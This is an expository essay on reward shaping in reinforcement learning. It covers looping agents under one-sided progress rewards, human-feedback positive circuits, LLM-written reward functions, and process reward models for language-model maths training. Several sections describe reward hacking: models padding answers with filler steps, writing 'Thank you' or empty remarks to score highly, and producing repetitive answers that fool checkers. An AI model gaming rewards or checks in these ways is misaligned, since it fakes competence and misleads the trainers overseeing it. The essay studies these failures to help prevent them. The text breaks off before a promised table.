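The easiest way to reward progress is to give the learner points for getting closer to the goal and deduct none for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid-world agents moved in loops under such a reward. Engineers, human trainers and language models have all produced rewards with similar faults.

### Paying for approach and ignoring retreat

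In the example graph, the consistent heuristic gives 4 at S, 3 at A, 2 at B and 0 at G. Suppose the trainer gives a bonus of 3 for each unit by which the estimate falls. Moving from S to A earns 3, and moving back earns nothing. The two moves cost 2 in total, so each lap gains 1. With γ = 1, the best route to the goal earns 12 in bonuses and costs 5, for a return of 7. A learner that does a hundred laps first gets 107, and if it never stops, its return grows without limit.

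Charging 3 for each unit by which the estimate rises would make the bonus potential-based, and a lap would cost 2 again.

A small bonus can hide the fault. With a bonus of 1 per unit, a lap on this graph still has a total reward of −1. But many tasks have no penalty for moves, and in those tasks a one-sided bonus of any size gives the loop a positive total reward. Discounting can also hide the fault. At γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 3, circling forever is worth 5.8 and the best route is worth 6.2, so the learner still finishes. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth 50.8 and the best route 6.9, so it circles instead. Changing the discount factor can therefore make a reward that worked well in one experiment fail in the next.

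### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A bicycle in a steady turn is also fairly stable, so circling helped the agent balance.

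In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell describe a similar problem with a soccer robot trained by David Andre and Astro Teller. Possession matters in soccer, so the robot got a reward for each touch of the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible. The reward was for an event that could recur while the state of the game hardly changed, so it was not even a one-sided difference. A potential that is higher when the robot has the ball would add reward for gaining possession and subtract the same amount for losing it. Ng and colleagues traced well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that were not differences of potentials, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

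Loops do less damage in tasks where the goal is to keep going. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave a small reward for pushing a cart in the direction its pole was leaning. Their reward for moving right or down on the grid had ruined learning when used directly, but this one did not, because a learner can keep collecting it only by keeping the pole up. However, a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright gets none of this reward, so the reward favours a constant wobble.

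### When the true reward is at fault

Another famous case looks similar but needs a different repair. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with its score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

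*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the points a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. But by OpenAI's account, the score was the whole reward, with nothing added, and the researchers had assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

Shaping cannot correct a faulty true reward, so the trainer first has to replace the score with a reward for finishing. The points for targets would then be an added signal, which the trainer could swap for a potential that rises along the course.

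Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Here too, the fix depends on whether that height was the whole reward or was added to a true reward for stacking.

Testing a reward with a weak learning algorithm may not reveal such faults. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm might find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss.

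### Rewards from human trainers

Some systems let a person watch the learner and press one key for reward and another for punishment. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected records of 46 people who had trained agents this way to play Tetris or to drive a car out of a valley. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward although their agents could not clear ten lines per game. The bias toward reward also grew as the learner improved, according to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025).

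Generous feedback is a problem for a learner that adds up future rewards. If any loop earns more reward than punishment, an undiscounted learner does better by repeating it than by reaching the goal, where the rewards stop. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Discounting may not prevent it. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50, and a trainer who sends 1 or −1 with each key press would struggle to make the goal worth more.

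To test this, Knox and Stone took 19 models of trainers' feedback from the car task and used each as the reward for a reinforcement learner. With γ = 1, all 19 learners ended with the worst possible performance, running until the time limit in every episode. With γ = 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the learners at γ = 1, and all five were moving in loops. Many learners had done well at first and then got much worse, as expected if they found the loops only after some time. Every learner also collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the learners were succeeding at their assigned objective.

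However, the original trainers had worked with agents that optimized only for immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that also optimized for future reward. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a 30-cell grid world, using one of five discount factors (γ) from the start. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 contained at least one profitable loop, including half of the models from trainers who had punished more than they rewarded, so punishing more than rewarding was not enough to prevent loops. Some trainers tried to adapt. One, with γ = 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and that only the punishment key worked.

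### Feedback as a comment on an action

These trainers may have been teaching well. Suppose a trainer on the example graph gives 1 for each correct move on S-A-B-G and −0.5 for going from A back to S, and that this feedback is the learner's only reward. Every signal is sensible, and a learner that picks the best-rated action in each state takes the best route. But a learner that maximizes total reward gets 3 for finishing and 0.5 for every lap between S and A, so with γ = 1 it keeps moving between S and A forever.

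*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people training a virtual animal expect it to maximise its total reward, or instead use reward and punishment to communicate which actions are right. Participants' feedback fitted the second model better. People who teach this way will praise an animal for returning to the correct path, because returning is the right action. Unless they punish straying at least as much, a reward-maximising learner can increase its total reward by leaving the path and coming back.

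*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) also concludes that a learner should interpret feedback as a comment on its behaviour, not as a reward to maximise. TAMER, the system behind the Knox and Stone experiments, does this in effect. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, which is the same as setting γ = 0. This removes the loops, but the trainer has to teach every step. If something blocks the usual path, the learner has no notion of a goal to help it find another. The 2017 paper adds that TAMER and similar methods assume feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy. That assumption fails if, for instance, a trainer praises a clumsy step from a beginner but not from an expert.

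Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reduced the problem in another way, by treating the task as one that never ends. Reaching the goal returns the learner to the start, where it can keep earning reward. In the example above, repeating the correct route would then earn 1 per move, while circling between S and A would earn only 0.25. In the grid world, this change led to generally good performance at every discount factor below 1. It also let far-sighted learners learn the goal's location as well as the steps towards it.

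This worked when the program could recalculate the value of every state many times between moves. When it concentrated its updates on states near the learner, as Q-learning does, performance fell, apparently because of the trainers' generosity again. More complex tasks usually require such local updates, so the fix may not work for them.

### Published driving rewards

Experts can make these mistakes too. Booth, Knox and colleagues observed that experts typically design dense rewards by ad hoc trial and error. They also found that experts, like the human trainers, tend to judge how good each action is in each state, even though the learning algorithm adds the rewards up.

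Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They developed eight sanity checks and found flaws in nearly every function they could apply them to. One check is for shaping that is not known to be safe, and another is for loopholes that a learner could exploit. Others test whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would and how much risk it allows.

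The check on risk takes simple arithmetic. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. The learner then prefers driving to staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below one half. No passenger would accept that risk, and the fault is in the true reward. Now suppose the designer adds a progress bonus that gives 10 over the whole trip, and that crashes happen halfway. A completed trip is then worth 20 and a crash −5, so the learner prefers driving at any crash risk below 80%. If the designer instead based the bonus on a potential that was zero at every ending, the car would lose its progress reward in a crash, and with γ = 1 the limit would return to one half. That limit would still be far too high, and only a better true reward could lower it further.

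### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write the reward function in place of an engineer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines how well this works. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a task description and wrote a Python function that calculated the reward for each step. A common policy-gradient method then trained an agent on that reward. In the "revised" condition, the agent first trained for 500 trial episodes. Claude then received the results with a list of suspected faults and rewrote its function, up to three times.

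The study covers nine grid-world tasks and four simulated robot tasks. The table gives the success rate at the end of training for five of the grid-world tasks, averaged over ten runs each. Each run used its own model-written function.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | Model's revised reward | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: fetch key, open door, reach goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
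| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup: fetch key, open door, take box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap: cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The worst first attempts rewarded something the agent could do on every step. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Fifty steps forward earned 1, the most the task itself gives for reaching the goal. Another function gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key, so the agent had a reason to delay, and its success rate in the trial run was 29%. The model then removed this reward and added a bonus for getting further to the right than before in the same episode, which an agent cannot collect by pacing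 back and forth. Success in the trial run rose to 67%, and after two more revisions the fully trained agent reached 99%.

On DoorKey, results depended far more on which function the model wrote than on luck in training. The standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points between training runs with the same function and 47.5 between functions. Generating three functions and keeping the one with the best trial run gave 92.3%.

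The table probably overstates the value of the diagnoses, because the revision prompts also contained general warnings, such as one against adding bonuses for every step. When the researchers kept those warnings but removed the diagnoses, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When they removed both, it was 68.6% and 11.5%. In a fairer test, first attempts and revisions shared the same detailed prompt, which advised the model to prefer one-time bonuses. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from warning the model about common faults.

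The automatic check for reward hacking was also unreliable. It raised an alarm whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Two robot running tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The program reported reward hacking after every trial run, and the model removed parts of the reward that had been helping. Turning the check off for these tasks stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve results.

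### Accepting rewards without a guarantee

The paper does not claim that its rewards guarantee policy invariance, but it defends one-time bonuses as an approximation of a potential. Suppose the state records which milestones the agent has reached, and the potential is the sum of their bonuses. If picking up the key is worth 0.2, doing so raises the potential by 0.2, and with γ = 1 the shaping reward equals the bonus. The approximation ignores the discount factor.

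The agent also keeps one-time bonuses when an episode ends, which it would not do with a true potential. On DoorKey this does little harm. Every successful route requires the key and the door, so if these milestones give 0.2 and 0.25, every success earns the same 0.45. A failed episode can also earn 0.45, but it misses the reward for the goal. With γ = 1, success therefore remains optimal and the ranking of successful routes stays the same. This argument fails if the best route can skip a milestone, as with a bonus for going from S to B on the example graph. Trainers who use such bonuses should therefore check that each one is given only once per episode and that every successful route earns it.

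The argument for accepting the remaining risk is that a guarantee about the optimum is of little use to a learner that never gets near it. Without shaping, the agent solved DoorKey in 2.3% of episodes. Letting a failed agent keep its bonuses also rewards it for getting close, whereas a correct potential with γ = 1 would take those bonuses back.

But added rewards do not always help. In FourRooms, all of them lowered the success rate, including those people wrote. The grid worlds also have a reliable test of success, which showed that the circling agent was failing even though its reward was high. A trainer who looked only at the reward would have judged it one of the best agents.

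## Step scores in language-model training

When a language model solves a maths problem, it writes its answer in steps, but a program can usually check only the final result. Trainers have therefore built models that score each step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds to that text, and the discount factor γ is commonly 1. Because the text only grows, the model can never return to an earlier state. But it can write another step that achieves nothing and still collect that step's score, which has the same effect as circling back to an earlier state.

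### What a process reward model predicts

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial answer and scores the latest step, usually from 0 to 1. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) sorts these models by what their training labels mean. Some are trained to predict whether the step is correct, often using human judgements as labels. Others are trained to predict the chance that the final answer will be right. Labels for this second kind come from having a language model finish the answer several times from that step and counting how many of the final answers are right.

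The chance of success is a natural potential because, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, it equals the expected return of the model that finishes the answers. A correctness score is more like a human trainer's comment on an action, since a step can be correct without bringing the solution closer.

The two are not always distinct in practice. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) completed each partial answer eight times and labelled the step correct if any completion succeeded. A poor step that leaves a one-in-eight chance of success can therefore get the same label as a decisive one.

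Both kinds of score can be high for filler, such as restating the problem, because it is not an error and does not reduce the chance of success.

Exploitable flaws in step scores matter little when the scores only choose among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested their scorer on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per problem. The answer with the best step scores was right for 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt. The model that wrote the answers had not trained on the scores, so it had not learned to exploit them.

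### Sums, differences and minimums

Suppose a scorer gives a problem a score of 0.5 before the model has written anything. The table compares three answers under four ways of turning step scores into a reward.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Sum of differences | Differences, final potential zero | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct solution | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
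| The same with five filler steps | 0.6, 0.8 six times, 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| One empty remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 0.95 |

Summing the scores adds 0.8 for every filler step, so the padded answer easily gets the highest total. Summing the differences adds 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the same step, because the total is the net change from 0.5 to the last score. But the empty remark then gets the highest total, and it also has the highest minimum score.

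Only the version with a final potential of zero treats all three answers alike, so that the choice between them depends on the true reward. The shaping theorem requires this equal treatment, which also limits how much the scores can help. In a basic policy gradient with complete returns, such shaping only changes the baseline. Trainers who want step scores to guide the model toward new behavior have therefore mostly used forms without the theorem's guarantee.

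### Repeated steps and a difference-based fix

Gao and colleagues added step scores to a reward for correct final answers, with a weight of 1 on each step score and 5 on success. With these weights, the short correct solution in the table receives a reward of 5 + 2.3 = 7.3, while a wrong answer with ten filler steps scored 0.8 each receives 8.

They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems and tested it on MATH.

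| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Success only | 30.6% |
| Success + summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Success + clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Success + differenced step scores | 30.7% |
| Success + clipped and differenced step scores | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance fell badly in later ones. The model had learned to write many short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One such answer had a total reward of 146.

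The clipping method subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. A step can then lose reward but never gain any, so a model can't raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps.

The difference method, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of a shaping reward. The last two steps are exceptions. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last gets only the success reward. For scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the step rewards are −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.6. The total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

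A policy gradient weights each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, the later step scores cancel, so this sum equals the step's own score plus the success reward. Training therefore uses each step score much as TAMER uses human feedback, as an assessment of a single action, while the success reward still counts in full.

Delta can change which policy is optimal. Suppose one opening step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, while another scores 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 55% of the time. With Gao and colleagues' weights, the expected reward is 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 for the first step and 0.5 + 2.75 = 3.25 for the second, so training favours the step that succeeds less often.

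The two fixes removed the harm but left little benefit. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both fixes changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with the success reward alone. Differences this small could be noise.

### Credit from the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on adding up the scores. Their alternative, PURE, values an answer by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then adds up the results as usual.

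A wrong answer with three steps of preliminary thinking and six of attempted solution illustrates the difference between summed and minimum credit. Summed credit made the thinking steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model could improve its score by thinking without ever attempting a solution. Minimum credit made every step less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

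The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for three models trained on about 8,000 problems. For the last column, a tenth of the problems also had a reward for correct final answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only, minimum credit | Step scores + 10% final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
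| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 updates, even when some problems had verified answers. After 80 updates, average accuracy had fallen from the starting model's 39.5% to about 30%. With minimum credit, training stayed stable for at least 200 updates and reached the same accuracy as final-answer rewards in about 30% as many updates.

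The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the last column is less reliable than it looks. About 4.5 of those points come from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The table also reports scores for the best saved version of each model rather than the last.

Minimum credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment with step scores alone, the model eventually began to exploit the scorer, in one case after 270 updates. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

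- **Thinking without solving.** The model writes only the kind of step that scores well. Summed credit encourages this.
- **One enormous step.** The model puts its whole answer into a single step. This happened when the program subtracted the average step score from every step, which penalised answers with more steps.
- **No steps at all.** The model writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer judges each piece of text without seeing what follows, so it gives a high score to a harmless remark even if no solution comes after it.

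The last kind ended the runs that used only step scores, and the table of three answers shows why minimum credit allows it. An empty remark can keep a higher minimum than a real solution because it has no steps that might be wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also reports other studies in which models wrote either many correct but needless steps or hardly any steps.

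Verified final answers greatly reduced the problem, but models can exploit them too. In a run with double weight on the step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. This happened partly because the true reward ignored the repetition.

### Training on step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, with one of two public process reward models as the only source of reward. They recorded accuracy, the true reward, during training but did not use it.

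The first scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The second, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detects the first error, and the reward was its lowest score for any step. This reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, but accuracy fell to 0%, and by then the model being trained had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

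These runs test two of the alternatives to summing the step scores: using the last step's score and using the minimum. The last step's score equals the sum of the differences in potential, apart from a constant for each problem, when the final potential is left in. Neither alternative prevented hacking once the scores had replaced the true reward.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the first scorer had rewarded by having another model rephrase the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. They conclude that about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it is hardly evidence of sound reasoning, given how few training problems the model could solve.

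The experiment is a severe test because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. Accuracy had little room to rise, and there was seldom a correct answer to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems and models that were either larger or specialised in maths, which may be why their models improved considerably before hacking began. Both results show that a trainer who watches only the step scores would not notice when training goes wrong.

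### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of success, and that this chance should belong to a different model, the prover. If the prover would solve the problem 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step has made progress of 0.2. Training then weights each step by

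(the learner's chance of success after the step) + α × (the prover's progress),

where α sets the importance of progress.

A step's progress is the change it makes in the chance that a model, called the prover, will succeed. Using the learner as the prover adds nothing, because a policy gradient already compares the outcome of each step with the learner's expected outcome before it. A very weak prover fails before and after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds from almost anywhere, so neither shows much progress. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the trained model only rephrased the question.

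A convenient prover is the learner given several attempts, which succeeds if any attempt does. Suppose a good step raises the learner's per-attempt chance of success from 10% to 20%. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step's progress is 0.25 instead of 0.10. With 32 attempts, the chance rises from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the progress is only 0.03.

The prover's chance of success is a potential, and it is not zero at the end. With exact values this does no harm to the optimum, because a finished answer is either right or wrong. The final potential is therefore 1 or 0, the same as the true reward, and the progress over a whole answer adds up to

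(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (the prover's chance of success at the start).

Adding this to the true reward only gives success more weight. A learner that added up all later progress would also gain no new direction from it, because the sum from any step onwards is the final result minus a baseline.

Setlur and colleagues' method avoids this by giving each step only its own progress, so a useful step in a failed answer can still gain weight, but the method loses the guarantee. Suppose one step raises the prover's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 but leaves the learner with a 0.2 chance, while another leaves the prover at 0.3 and gives the learner 0.3. With α = 1, the first step scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the second scores 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. Choosing the first step helps if the learner can discover how the prover would continue, but otherwise it does harm. Setlur and colleagues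 therefore recommend provers that clearly distinguish the learner's steps without ranking them too differently from the learner.

They tested the method on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A separate network learned to predict the prover's progress, since measuring it for every step would take a lot of computation. The models were more than 7% more accurate on MATH than models trained on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. Both soon became better than their provers, but the scores still helped.

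Later papers have mostly borrowed the idea. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the progress formula as a baseline for its reward design. No one seems to have independently replicated the sixfold speed-up yet, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other models and tasks.

### A reasoning score described as potential-based

In February 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claimed policy invariance for a score of the whole reasoning text. They trained a scorer on pairs of correct answers, so that it would judge how well organised and efficient the reasoning was, and not whether the result was right. Their reward is

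r = r_v × (0.8 + 0.2q),

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reasoning score on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof of invariance defines a potential for every partial answer, equal to its reasoning score if the final answer is correct and zero otherwise. Because the empty answer has zero potential, the rewards given by the differences in potential add up to the finished answer's potential, discounted by its length.

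The proof fails at the terminal condition, which requires the potential of a finished answer to be zero. Setting it to zero would make the total shaping reward zero and remove the reasoning score from the reward. The theorem also requires the potential to be a function of the state, but this potential depends on whether the answer will turn out to be correct, which a partial answer does not determine.

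The reward changes the set of optimal policies. For example, two correct answers with q = 0.9 and q = 0.2 are equally good under the true reward, but they receive 0.98 and 0.84 under this one. The scorer is meant to separate such answers, which no potential-based reward can do.

The change is harmless if the model can find the highest-scoring answer to each problem separately. Every correct answer scores at least 0.8 and every wrong one scores zero, so the highest-scoring answer is still correct. But a real model has limited capacity and may have to choose between general approaches. An approach that is right 90% of the time with q = 0.1 scores 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738 on average. Another that is right 80% of the time with q = 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, so training favors the less accurate approach.

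The formula does limit the loss of accuracy. A policy's average reward is always between 0.8 and 1 times its accuracy, so the policy with the highest reward must be at least 80% as accurate as the most accurate policy available. This is a weaker guarantee than invariance, but summed step scores have no such limit.

Across three models, the method raised average accuracy on maths and science benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points over training on correct answers alone. These gains don't depend on the invariance claim and may even require it to be false, since a reward that treated all correct answers alike could not have taught the model to prefer better reasoning.

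### The case for scoring steps

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that rewarding only the final answer can encourage a model to guess or to invent its reasoning afterwards. *PRIME* (2026) tested the effect of also having a large language model judge whether the reasoning was consistent. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion.

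Step scores can also teach useful habits. In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained with step scores explicitly checked its result in 47.7% of answers, compared with 22.7% for a model trained on outcomes alone. The comparison covered only problems that both models had solved, so it shows a change in style rather than a gain in accuracy. Checking may still help on other problems.

The clearest evidence comes from a task in which a program can compute the right score for the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees a decision and measure exactly how well an explanation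 matches. The researchers trained models with about 4 billion parameters on this exact score and on several flawed versions of it. The starting model had an exact score of 0.731.

| What the training reward checked | Reported score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the causes | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features guarantee the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
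| Whether the causes are among the named features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Rewarding the reasoning worked well when the score was exact. The model learned almost nothing from being rewarded for the decision alone, because every answer in a group soon got the full reward, leaving no difference to learn from in 137 of 150 updates.

Two of the flawed scorers did not penalise unnecessary features, so the models learned to pad their explanations. In one late example, a model named eight features when three were enough. The padding recurred in all ten repeat runs, to varying degrees. Random errors in the scorer only weakened learning, and errors that rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher did little harm. The most important factor was whether the scorer was too generous to something the model could easily do more of.

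Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these outcomes fairly well before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two. People training maths models could run a similar test with padded, repetitive and empty answers. Gao and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that their unmodified step scores favoured solutions with repeated or meaningless steps.

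### Current practice

According to a June 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues, most published methods for training language models use policy gradients without a learned value function. These methods typically give one reward at the end of the answer. The reward comes from an answer checker, a set of tests or a model that judges the whole response. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

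Researchers who still use step scores often make them depend on a verified result. Zhang and colleagues multiply the two, so a wrong answer gets no reward however good its reasoning looks. *VeriGate* (2026) also uses an outcome check to control when step scores count. Such a gate stops empty remarks and padded wrong answers from earning reward, but a model can still pad correct answers, so the trainer still has to limit the reward for extra steps. A gate also withholds step scores when every attempt fails, which is when a sign of progress would be most useful.

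## Visual and language models as judges of progress

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but it cannot easily determine from a camera image whether a robot has opened the right drawer. Engineers have usually written a separate progress measure for each task, often using object positions available only in a simulator. General models that interpret images or text can now estimate progress instead, given an instruction and a record of what a robot or software agent has done. Some trainers use the estimate as a potential to supplement a true reward, and others use it as the reward itself.

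### Choosing between two images

The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* shows a model two camera images and a short description of the goal. The model lists what the images have in common, describes how they differ with respect to the goal, and then picks one or states no preference. A small network learns from these answers to give each image a number r. It predicts that the model will prefer the first image with probability

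e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The potential is Φ(s) = 0.9σ(r), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, and terminal states have a potential of zero. In the experiments, episodes end only at a time limit, so this zero is correct only if the learner treats reaching the limit as a terminal state.

The method needs many comparisons, so the experimenters used fairly small models, which were often wrong. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, 60% to 75% of the answers were correct. On four simpler-looking tabletop tasks, accuracy was 59% for pressing a button, 55% for opening a window, and 48% for both opening a door and opening a drawer. Always picking the same position would score 49.5%. On the tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although the experimenters showed every pair in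 both orders.

Shaping still worked better than the true reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the door and the drawer. Adding a learned preference score directly to the true reward, without taking differences, helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others.

One experiment measured the effect of wrong answers by replacing the model with a program that knew the object positions and reversing a fixed share of its answers at random. On the door task, shaping sped up learning when at least 60% of the answers were correct. With fewer than half correct, the learner started more slowly than an unshaped one. Even with every answer reversed, it eventually learned the task and overtook the unshaped learner. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than knowledge of the task, perhaps from more varied exploration. A comparison with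 a random potential would show how much of the benefit is unrelated to task knowledge.

### Scoring progress towards a subgoal

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, ask a language model for a number instead of a comparison. The model first splits the task into subgoals. It then reads a description of the current state and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal, g. The potential Φ(s,g) is this score times a constant c, and the shaping reward is

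F = γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g).

They claim that this preserves the optimal policies however wrong the scores are, but two errors undermine the claim.

The first is that they do not set terminal potentials to zero. Their proof assumes that episodes never end, so the leftover potential shrinks to nothing, but their numerical check uses a task that ends after two steps. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, the shaped return is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the leftover potential. The four potentials they tried all happened to keep the same policy optimal, but their claim covers any bounded potential, including one that is −3 at the goal and zero elsewhere. With that potential, finishing would return 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53, while a learner that never finishes loses at most 1.

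The second error is that both terms of F use the old subgoal. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent picks up a key, which completes its first subgoal and brings the potential to 1. The program then switches to the next subgoal, whose potential is 0. The next step subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the agent keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. Changing F to γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g), where g′ is the new subgoal, would restore the cancellation.

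Hounwanou and colleagues have no evidence on learning speed because they set c to zero in their only reinforcement learning experiment. Scoring would have taken about two model calls per step, which was too slow for their hardware. They acknowledge that bad scores could slow learning by any amount.

### Milestones for software agents

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act through text in simulated household tasks and school science experiments. They first gave seven off-the-shelf models two records of the same task and asked which agent had made more progress. The models were right 92.5% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The household test left out pairs with nearly equal progress, which made it somewhat easier.

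A comparison alone does not give a potential, so Zhao and colleagues added milestones with numerical values. A model reads the task and one successful demonstration, then writes four to ten intermediate milestones, each with a value between 0 and 1. For a task that involves washing a cup, these might be seeing the cup (0.10), picking it up (0.25) and carrying it to the sink (0.40). During training, a fixed model matches the agent's current state to a milestone, and that milestone's value becomes Φ. The models chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing.

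The researchers then trained three small language models in two ways, one using only success or failure and the other adding differences in potential. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

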